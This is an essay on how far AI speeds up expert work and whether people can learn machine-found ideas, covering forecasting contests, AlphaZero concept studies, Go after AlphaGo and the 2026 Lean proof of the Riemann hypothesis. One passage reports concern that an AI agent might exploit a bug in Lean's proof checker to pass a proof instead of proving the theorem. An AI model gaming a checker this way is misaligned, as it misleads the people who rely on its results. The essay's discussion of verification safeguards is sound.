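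Work is also hard to speed up when only an expert can judge the result. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. Its report, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), found that no model met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Of the two models in the title, Claude Fable 5.2 did better, with an average of 82 percent. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so more time to revise might not have helped them much. An employer would still have to pay someone to find the faults, and a faster model would not make that person read faster.

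### Forecasting contests

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that in many fields, people already perform about as well as possible. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially those working in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. In their view, chance plays such a large part in these events that more thinking would help little.

The results from 2026 are mixed. AI systems took the top two places in that summer's Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). No AI had won it before. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports that, on questions from May to August, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was about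 as small in spring 2026, down from 20 points in spring 2025.

The prediction has only narrowly held for teams. The bots caught up quickly and then stayed level for two seasons. That would happen if both sides were close to the best possible score, but also if the bots were about to overtake. Averaging the two teams' forecasts would be one way to find out. If the average clearly beat both teams, neither could have reached the limit.

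AI forecasting would be very useful even if it only ever matched the accuracy of professionals. A team of ten people can study only so many questions in a week, while an operator can run a separate copy of a bot for every question. A charity that could never afford a forecasting team could get a decent estimate of next month's grain prices in every district where it works.

### Which work gains most

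Work gains most from faster thinking when someone can check each attempt quickly and reliably. A fast thinker can then make many attempts and keep the best one. The times in this table are rough.

| Work | How to check an attempt | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Run a proof checker | Seconds to hours |
| Translating a program | Compare it with the original | Minutes to hours |
| AI research | Train and test a model | Hours to months |
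| Research report | Have an expert read it | Hours to days |
| Forecast | See what happens | Weeks to years |
| New drug | Test it on patients | Years |

The number of results to check matters as well as the wait. An expert can read a report within hours, but ten thousand agents could each produce one, and nobody has enough experts to read them all. A proof checker can handle ten thousand proofs if someone buys more computers. Work that can be divided into parts also gains more, because most of the speed now comes from running many copies at once.

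These categories can change. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners rebuilt the factories, and laboratories might likewise gain more from AI once people redesign them around it. A robot that ran tests all night would shorten the wait between an idea and its result. In the 100-day project, cutting the tests from ten days to one would raise the maximum possible speed-up from 10 times to 100 times. Thinking a thousand times faster would then speed up the project nearly ten times as much as before.

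## What people have learned from programs that beat them at games

Board games are a good place to test whether people can be taught a machine's concepts, because some programs clearly know more about a game than any person does, and it is possible to measure whether their pupils have learned anything. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, notes that no human Go player has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Elo ratings predict results from the difference between two players' ratings, and these ratings imply that the best human would win about one game in 1,600.

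Games also avoid the abstraction barrier, because a program can learn them through self-play. The original AlphaGo started from records of human games, but AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used none. AlphaZero plays chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game is still the usual example of a machine finding a move that people had missed. The move was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone. Players learn to play it on the third or fourth line from the edge of the board, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move.

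In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' stories about surprising AI behaviour, David Silver of DeepMind recalls that when a game-playing program made one move, some players thought the operator had made a mistake. The move turned out to be brilliant, and Silver says players now consider it reasonable. So people could understand the move once they had seen it work, though it was very hard to think of.

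Ke Jie, then the world's top player, lost 3–0 to a stronger version of AlphaGo in 2017. Afterwards he said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", as *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports. A few months later, AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten him.

He was probably too hard on human players. Over the centuries, they have worked out standard corner sequences in Go, called joseki. Silver recalls that during 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero found all the joseki that people played. It later dropped some of them in favour of its own, which professionals now study.

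### Human concepts in a network that saw no human games

The joseki show that a self-taught program can arrive at the same moves as people, but its reasons might be quite different. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked inside AlphaZero's network to find out. They included Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion.

Researchers used a method called probing to look for human concepts in a chess network. One such concept is the passed pawn, a pawn that no enemy pawn can stop from reaching the far end of the board. A researcher collects thousands of positions, notes which ones contain a passed pawn, and records the numbers that one layer of the network produces for each position. The researcher then finds a weighted sum of those numbers that predicts whether a position contains a passed pawn, and tests it on new positions. If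 the prediction works better from the layer's numbers than from the raw board, the network has computed something relevant to the concept.

Many human concepts passed this test, including complicated ones such as mobility, which is roughly how freely the pieces can move. Early in training, AlphaZero judged a position mainly by who had more pieces. King safety and mobility became important much later. Chess teachers introduce these ideas in about the same order. A second training run developed very similarly, which suggests that the game itself makes some concepts useful to anyone who plays it well.

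The probes usually recovered a concept only in part, and probing can't show that the network uses the information it contains. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) report a more mixed result from another network that plays at grandmaster level. Their probes detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in the early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper ones. Lomasov and colleagues describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations". Another possible explanation is that the last layers have to choose a move, which may no longer require a description of the position. Deciding between these explanations would require finding out what the deeper layers represent.

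### Searching for concepts that people lack

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to start from the network and find chess concepts that people don't have. Probing, by contrast, starts from a human concept and looks for it in the network.

The researchers began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger one would score about 61 percent against the weaker. The knowledge behind the stronger version's choices in those positions came late in training, so it was unlikely to be simple.

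When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores many possible continuations and settles on one. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it chose with others that it explored and rejected. At each step, they recorded the numbers that a layer produced on the chosen line (call the list z⁺) and on a rejected line (z⁻). They then looked for a list of weights, v, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step,

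where the dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. Suppose a layer produced only three numbers, and these were 5, 2 and 7 on the chosen line and 1, 2 and 8 on the rejected one. The weights 1, 0 and 0 would satisfy the condition, since they give 5 for the chosen line and 1 for the rejected one. A real layer produces up to 16,384 numbers, and many lists of weights will do. The method picks the one with the smallest total weight, which is usually a list with mostly zeros. (All zeros would satisfy the inequality as written, so a working version has to demand some minimum gap.)

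The result is a direction in the network's space of numbers. The chosen line goes further in that direction than the rejected ones, so the direction may correspond to the goal of that line. It may also correspond to something people already know, or to a quirk of one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered the candidate directions twice.

The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught to another program. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved during training, that picked the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20 percent of positions involving the concept. The researchers trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead helped much less. After 50 passes through a small set of well-chosen examples, the student did as well on the concept as it would have after 10,000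 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training.

The second filter tested for novelty. In one layer, positions from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, and positions from grandmasters' games in only 7,857, so AlphaZero's games seemed to contain something extra. Schut and colleagues tried to reconstruct each concept from the main directions in the human games, and again from those in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if the reconstruction from AlphaZero's games was always closer. The test is sensible but indirect, because a concept that grandmasters understand but rarely get to use might pass as new.

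The first stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates and the second removed 27.1 percent of the rest. Out of 10,000 candidates, about 240 would survive the first stage and 175 would survive both. Schut and colleagues attribute the first figure to the choice of student, which had to be a version of AlphaZero that didn't yet know the concept, so the figure shouldn't be read as the share of AlphaZero's concepts that nobody can learn.

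### Teaching four grandmasters

The pupils were four of the strongest chess players in the world. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, names them as Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, which differed from player to player.

In the first phase, the grandmasters solved four puzzles per concept without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

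| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

(The 2025 version gives the last score as 7 of 15, but its stated gain of 6 percentage points fits 7 of 16.)

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moves a bishop straight to a good square near the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further up the board, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to chase it away, and then retreats it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakens the defence of Black's king, though the detour seems to achieve nothing at first. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved.

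Each part of this plan is familiar, since strong players often provoke weaknesses and sometimes sacrifice queens. The combination surprised the grandmaster because the usual principles recommend something else in this position. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what this puzzle has in common with others for the same concept, and they could describe the concept only loosely. The grandmaster's score still rose from zero to two out of four.

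All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 25 percent to 46 percent. That is encouraging, but the experiment was tiny. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, for which Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because whole-number changes with that average and that pattern of rises and falls would have a standard error of at least 0.32. Even so, luck alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

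The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's strange solutions, a grandmaster might simply start looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, though they think players at this level are less susceptible to it. They ran the right control on the student program, training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They could have run the same control on people if they had found four more willing grandmasters.

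The study also can't show that people could learn all of AlphaZero's concepts. The grandmasters saw only concepts that the student program had learned from examples, and the search covered only concepts that correspond to a single direction in the network. If AlphaZero has concepts that are alien to people, the most alien ones are the most likely to have been excluded.

The lack of improvement on five concepts also doesn't show that people can't learn them. Only one player tried each concept, with a handful of puzzles and limited time. The players got no explanation in words and couldn't ask AlphaZero what it would do against a different reply, restrictions that would also make it hard for a human coach to teach chess.

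### Human Go after AlphaGo

Go offers a much larger sample, because professionals have been studying with superhuman programs since 2017. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They judged each move by comparing it with a superhuman program's choice.

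According to Scientific American's account of the study, the quality of human Go moves stayed about the same for 66 years and started to rise after AlphaGo's victories. Players also began trying new moves earlier in the game. New moves had on average been worse than familiar ones before AlphaGo, but Shin and colleagues found that novelty was associated with better play afterwards.

The timing suggests that the programs caused the improvement, but other things changed in those years too. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a natural experiment that provides better evidence. Korean professionals doing military service had no access to the new programs, and their play did not improve significantly, while that of their colleagues outside the army did.

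It is less clear how much the players understood. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) studied 750,990 moves from 25,033 games, or 30 per game, and found a clear improvement after a program became publicly available. *Computers and chess masters* reports that the improvement levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years, and that younger players gained more than older ones. A player can memorize good opening moves without knowing why they are good. But opponents soon leave the memorized lines, and someone who had only memorized them would then not know how to continue.

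Beheim's history of Go makes the change look smaller. He studied 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024, mainly by their first two moves. The mix of openings shifted sharply in 2018 but soon settled, and no new family of openings appeared. In the 1930s, by contrast, young Japanese professionals had overturned opening theory without machines.

The two findings are compatible because players can improve a great deal while starting in the same way as before. Two moves are enough to identify a family of openings, but a game of Go can last for hundreds of moves. The findings suggest that the programs mostly refined what people already knew. Programs that taught themselves ended up with many of the same openings as people, although Ke Jie thought computers had shown that humans were "completely wrong".

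Beheim adds that AlphaGo's style was not necessarily revolutionary in 2016, but would have been in 1916, and that players in feudal Japan would have found it totally alien. Those players had the same kind of brain as Lee Sedol but lacked a few centuries of other people's games to study, so they would have been limited by their training.

People have also learned from one program how to beat another. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Its games showed that KataGo often fails to detect when a large ring of its own stones is in danger. The strategy for exploiting this is simple, and a decent human opponent would anticipate it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the strategy and used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top program, without computer help during play.

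### Passing on a strategy that a machine found

In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary people, without a professional Go player's years of training and strong reason to learn, could learn a machine's strategy and teach it to others after the machine was no longer available.

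Their 1,155 participants played a simple game online. Each player made ten moves through a network of nodes, winning or losing points on every move. A cautious player could collect 200 points on every move, for a total of 2,000. But a player who accepted three losses of 50 points could reach a part of the network where moves were worth 400, and finish with up to 2,650. The players could see only the next available moves, so the early losses looked like mistakes.

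Brinkmann and colleagues set up 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the groups, three of the first-generation players were machines, which had practised on 1,000 networks in about five minutes. The first human players had time to practise on six networks. From the second generation on, each person saw the scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and copied that player's moves on four networks. They were not told which players were machines. Every network was new to them, so memorizing a route would not help.

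Only one of the 600 people in the all-human groups discovered the better strategy, and four others then learned it from that person. In the groups that started with machines, 90 percent of the second generation chose to learn from a machine. The strategy lasted through every later generation in nine of these 15 groups and eventually died out in the other six. Between 30 and 50 percent of the people in each generation of these groups also described the strategy in writing, though they knew the next players would never read what they wrote.

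The game was designed to produce this result, and the strategy is simply to accept some losses at the start. People missed it because they dislike losing points and had little time to explore, so the game is a test of discovery. It still shows that a strategy can be almost impossible for people to find under given conditions but easy for them to learn. This seems to be true of most of the best-known machine ideas in games, including move 37.

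In pilot experiments, Brinkmann and colleagues also tried strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves, and people could neither learn them nor pass them on. The sequences were too long to master in a short online game, but participants with more time and a way to take notes might have managed.

Players may also understand a machine's strategy and decline to use it, so their moves alone don't always show what they have understood. Diplomacy is a board game about alliances among the European powers before the First World War. Dharna and colleagues describe how Diplodocus, a program from Meta, played Germany as a naval power, which left the country's western border almost undefended. The expert player Markus Zijlstra explains that this worked because France did not see a German fleet as a threat, so it usually didn't attack. He suspects that copying the strategy would improve his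 average results, but he hates the idea of throwing away a game he might otherwise do well in.

### Concepts that have no name

Grandmasters can learn a concept from examples because they already know so much chess. People in other fields may need a description of the concept, and Schut and colleagues point out that a truly new concept may need a new word.

Researchers have started to look for unnamed concepts in models of biology. Elana Simon and James Zou examined a model trained on the sequences of natural proteins. They trained a second network to represent the model's internal numbers with a few active units from a very large set, hoping that each unit would stand for one thing. In some layers, more than 2,000 units matched known biological features, such as the sites where a protein binds to another molecule. Many others matched nothing in the databases. Simon and Zou had a language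 model describe what activated a unit, then tested the description by using it to predict the unit's activity on new proteins.

This check is close to the right test of a concept because it measures whether a description helps with new cases. Units that fail it are harder to interpret and might represent undiscovered biology, a mixture of unrelated things, or noise.

A puzzling ability can also have a fairly simple basis. In January 2026 the companies Goodfire and Prima Mente reported on a model that detects signs of Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. They found that it relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments. Researchers had not been using fragment length to detect Alzheimer's, but it is a concept people can understand.

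In 2025, John Hewitt, Been Kim and colleagues added a made-up word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent the word. The training examples paired requests containing the word with a certain kind of answer, such as flattering or very short ones. The model learned to give that kind of answer when a request contained the word. The researchers then asked the model what the word meant, and tested its definition by putting it into a request in place of the word.

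The definitions often worked and made sense to people too, but a few worked only on machines. For a word that stood for very short answers, one model offered "lack" as a synonym, and asking the model for a "lack" answer did make its replies shorter. English speakers would be unlikely to guess that "lack" could have this meaning, even though the idea of a short answer is familiar.

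## Whether people can understand proofs written by machines

In games, people can test a machine's idea by playing it. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof that nobody has followed, so people can know that a statement is true before anyone understands why. This happened in the autumn of 2026 with several famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous.

### How a computer checks a proof

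A formal proof includes every step, even those that an ordinary proof leaves for readers to fill in. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that each formal proof is checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People could in theory do this checking by hand, but there are usually far too many steps.

Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is always even. If the numbers are 2m and 2n, their sum is 2m + 2n, which equals 2(m + n), which is even. To check that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), the computer compares the equation with a rule it already has, x·y + x·z = x·(y + z), and the two match if x is 2, y is m and z is n. The check doesn't depend on what "even" means, so it would work just as well if someone replaced the word with "purple" throughout.

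In Lean, the most popular system for writing formal proofs, a small program called the kernel does this checking. As long as the kernel works, the AI that writes a proof can be unreliable. Breitner recounts in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that powerful AI models became very good at finding bugs that year, and people discovered several in the kernel and in similar programs. Some users worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner hasn't seen an agent try this unless asked to, but he still wrote a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

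The compiler, the operating system and the chip must still be trusted. Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, point out that a flaw in Intel's Pentium processor caused errors in some divisions in 1994, and ask how anyone can trust a verifier that nobody can fully verify. The practical answer is to use several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages and run on different machines, so that a false proof would have to get past all of them.

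A computer can also correctly check a proof of the wrong statement. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a careless translation would be false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, so someone would notice the mistake. A translation that accidentally required a and b to be equal would be worse, because it would be true and fairly easy to prove.

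Buzzard therefore wants people to ask four questions about any such proof. Does the statement in the code mean what mathematicians take the theorem to mean? Does the code compile? Does the code prove that statement? And could the proof be exploiting a bug? The first question can take a lot of work to answer. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about symmetry. Its statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has not yet met anyone who claims to have checked all the important ones.

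### Earlier proofs by computer

Mathematicians have argued about computer proofs since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They showed that every map must contain at least one of 1,936 arrangements of regions, and that the smallest map needing more than four colours could contain none of them, so no such map exists. A computer spent thousands of hours checking the individual arrangements. Anyone can follow the strategy, and a patient person could check any one arrangement, so only the proof's length makes it hard for people to check.

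A problem about Pythagorean triples led to a much longer proof in 2016. The problem is whether one can colour every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. The proof takes up about 200 terabytes, according to Yu and Jia. Reading it at 20 characters a second without a break would take about 300,000 years.

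Nobody knows a deeper reason why the colouring fails at 7,825, and there may not be one. If there isn't, the proof contains no concept that people lack, and they are missing only the details of an enormous number of cases.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly the primes are spread out. The zeta function, which encodes the primes, is zero at infinitely many points. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, states the hypothesis in its usual form, that all of these points lie on a single line, apart from a well-understood set. If this is true, the number of primes stays as close as possible to its expected value. For example, a standard formula predicts about 78,628 primes below a million, and the true number is 78,498. The hypothesis guarantees that this error is at most about 550.

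On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved it, along with a more general version. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code in some 175,000 files, but no paper explaining the argument.

Other people confirmed the proof within a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in it. All four of Buzzard's questions had good answers. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had vetted it long before. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several checkers then accepted the proof, including con-leche. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that another, nanoda, checked the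 whole proof in 28 minutes.

A person who spent ten seconds on each line, eight hours a day, would need 16 years to read the proof. A week after the announcement, Landymore (2026) called it "basically incomprehensible" in the Futurism article *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had originally said that a written version came to more than 250,000 pages and that posting such "slop" would be inappropriate. Three days later he admitted that this length was a joke. He had let the text grow because he found big numbers funny, and the real figure was about 60,000 pages. "I bet most is unnecessary in the end," he added.

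The long draft was also badly written. For example, its first theorem opened with the obvious point that a number other than one half is either greater or less than one half.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge's guess soon proved right. Volunteers first tried to shrink the code with automated tools that deleted whatever the final theorems didn't use. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that this removed only about 8 percent and the trimmed version never compiled. Then, on November 25, three days before the Futurism article appeared, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a complete rewrite, also made with Claude. It comes in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. At ten seconds a line, the compact edition would take 26 working days to read.

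Rubinstein (2026) confirms in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the compact edition proves the same five theorems as the original and passed every check. So more than 99 percent of the original's length was not due to the difficulty of the theorem.

Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to a proof of just under 1,300 pages, assuming the original corresponded to 250,000 pages. With Alpöge's corrected figure of 60,000, the same calculation gives about 310 pages. Neither number is reliable, because a line of compact code contains more than a line of wasteful code, but both are within the range of proof lengths that mathematicians have read before.

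Even the long version was mostly familiar material. The final argument makes up 6.6 percent of it, and the rest builds tools, many of them well-established theory that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. Adding such missing theory can be enough to make a formal proof enormous. Buzzard explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that Anthropic's September formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines of code, yet followed an account of the proof that three mathematicians had written in 1995.

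| Theorem | Formal proof | Version for human readers |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture (how densely spheres can be packed) | About 500,000 lines | A few hundred pages, written first |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million lines | An exposition from 1995 |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 20 | 17 million lines | None |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 25 | 76,000 or 300,000 lines | Partial guides |

### How much of the Riemann proof people can follow

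*How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), an illustrated online guide, divides the proof into 14 components and three main stages. The proof's outline is easier to follow than its reputation suggests.

The first stage shows that a certain weighted sum over the primes stays below a ceiling, only slightly higher than the square root of x, for every x in certain ranges. A range that starts at 10,000 ends at a million, and there are such ranges arbitrarily far out. The second stage shows that a zero to the right of the line would be incompatible with this ceiling, so there are no zeros there. The third stage uses a known symmetry of the zeta function, which pairs each zero on one side of the line with one on the other, to show that there are none on the left either.

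Nearly all the difficulty is in the first stage, which relies on a long chain of theta lifts. A theta lift is a way to turn one highly symmetric function into another. The chain has about √x lifts, or about a thousand when x = 1,000,000. Claude, not Alpöge, suggested how long the chain should be. Nobody can hold a thousand lifts in mind at once, but understanding the chain may not require it. If every lift works in the same way, a person who understands one lift and how it connects to the next understands them all.

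Existing explanations stop at the same point. Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide online the day after the announcement and expanded it to 265 pages the next day, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. It still relies on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove, though the Lean code contains a complete proof. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), published on December 2, gives a much shorter derivation but leaves one arithmetic bound unproved. Interest in the proof is high. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on December 1 to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about it.

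The original 17 million lines were too long for people to understand. The remaining difficulty seems to be mostly a lack of training. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Few people know all of that, and even Alpöge is not an expert in some of the areas involved. People may also be unable to hold enough of the argument in mind at once, if its parts turn out to make sense only together. But they have had only two weeks to explain the proof fully, which is much too short a time to conclude that they can't do so in principle.

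### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

People were quicker to understand the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. OpenAI's AI had refuted it the month before with an unexpectedly fast algorithm for the logic puzzle 3-SAT. A 3-SAT puzzle consists of many yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions such as "Ann comes to dinner, or Bob comes, or Carol stays away". At least one part of each condition has to be true.

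OpenAI published its refutation with a Lean proof, and Lance Fortnow reported that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The original was therefore hard to follow because of how it was written, or because nobody had yet looked for a simpler proof. Even a lack of training wasn't a serious obstacle, since specialists already had the background they needed.

The comparison with the Riemann hypothesis is a little unfair, because people can run an algorithm on a small puzzle to see what it does but can't try out a chain of theta lifts so easily. Still, both cases are evidence against judging a machine's ideas by the first version it writes.

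### OpenAI's October release

Most of the machine-written mathematics of 2026 has received far less attention. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers at once. The event is also called the "Mathocalypse", the title of a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, Häggström (2026) recalls declaring that day arguably the most earth-shattering in the history of mathematics.

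Many mathematicians were less impressed by the papers than by the results. Melissa Lee of Monash University, quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), said that a senior colleague had found one of his favourite problems among those solved. He tried to read the paper and told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin".

Some of the difficulty comes from bad writing. In another October post, theHigherGeometer quotes a commentator who found that even experts struggled with most of the papers. A colleague of the commentator had asked Claude to rewrite the paper on the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions, and got a better version. The commentator wondered why OpenAI hadn't done the same. If a second machine can make a paper clearer by rewriting it, the paper's ideas weren't the main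 obstacle to understanding it.

Readers also can't assume that a computer has checked each result. According to Buzzard, about 45 percent of the papers came with some Lean code. He counts 290 theorems with code, but for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the main result. For example, one paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. It has retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

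In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, a post written soon after the release, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome the idea of a large formal library but warn that a rushed one would probably do lasting damage. The Riemann code, for example, contained years' worth of standard theory, but only one of its 175,000 files had any comments, so nobody could easily reuse it.

### Proofs that may have no short version

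Yu and Jia make the best case that some machine proofs will remain beyond human understanding. The longest human proofs are built from intermediate results and main ideas, which an expert can summarize. Proofs from AI systems often have little visible structure, and removing any step may break them. Logicians have also shown that some true statements have no short proof within a given system. Yu and Jia think AI may be proving such statements.

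Some fairly short statements must have absurdly long proofs, because no rule can calculate, from a statement's length, how long its shortest proof could be. With such a rule, a computer could settle whether any statement is provable by trying every proof up to that length. But in 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can do this for all statements.

This limit on length also applies to machines, which could get further than a person but would soon run out of time and storage. A stronger set of axioms can also make some of these proofs much shorter. And although such statements exist, the ones mathematicians care about may not be among them. The Riemann proof looked like a good candidate in November, when it had 17 million lines and nothing that automated tools could easily cut, but five days later it was more than 200 times shorter.

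As a remedy, Yu and Jia propose that every machine proof should have a simplified version that suits the reader's time and ability and stays close enough to the original in meaning. They concede that this may be impossible for some proofs. The proof of the result about Pythagorean triples could well be one of them. A reader can learn how the computer divided the problem into cases, but any summary of why every case fails might just be a list of the cases.

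### Whether the proofs contain new ideas

A proof can be long and unreadable without containing any new concepts. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, thinks this may be true of the Riemann proof. Its approach reminds him of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching further ahead than any person could. By his account, experts have so far found nothing in it that amounts to a new branch or style of mathematics. This is only a first impression, because Zador isn't a mathematician and based his analysis on automatic sorting of the code.

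In March the mathematician Terence Tao had said that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected. Something close to the second seems to have happened. In Boden's terms this would be combinational creativity, though on an unusual scale. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, adds that the work took months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. He is probably right that this guidance mattered, and it counts against the idea that the proof is alien, because Alpöge could hardly have steered the work without understanding where it was going.

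In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes one of his own best theorems as shockingly easy to prove. The hard part was sensing that there ought to be a theorem of that kind and finding definitions that made it easy to express. He never published the paper in a journal, but other mathematicians adopted its definitions, which ended up in a 700-page book. His example suggests that the best evidence that a machine has had a new idea would be a definition or method of its own that people use for something else.

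In at least one case, a person has read a machine's argument, seen what was valuable in it and built on it within weeks. OpenAI had included among its results an argument about a question related to the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge recognized it as a variant of a method that Sergei Stepanov had used in the 1960s on an easier counterpart of the hypothesis, and it became one of the starting points for his work with Claude. The idea was partly Stepanov's, which may be why Alpöge could recognize it.

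The chain of theta lifts may become another if someone applies it to a different problem. So far, Rubinstein and Holtz both use it only to explain the same theorem. Outside such famous cases, there is little evidence of new theory. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026), a mathematician who uses language models a great deal, reports seeing little sign that they can build a theory over time or decide which results should organize a paper.

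### Whether an unread proof is knowledge

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think a proof has to be something people can grasp and share. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that proof is special because it frees people from having to take anyone's word. In principle, a person can go through a proof alone and see that the conclusion follows. With 17 million lines of Lean, everyone has to trust the computer.

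Mathematicians already accept many results on each other's word, as De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills about ten thousand journal pages, and most of the people who rely on it have read very few of them. Readable proofs can also be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. The unreadable proof gives a much stronger reason to believe its theorem than Masullo's draft does.

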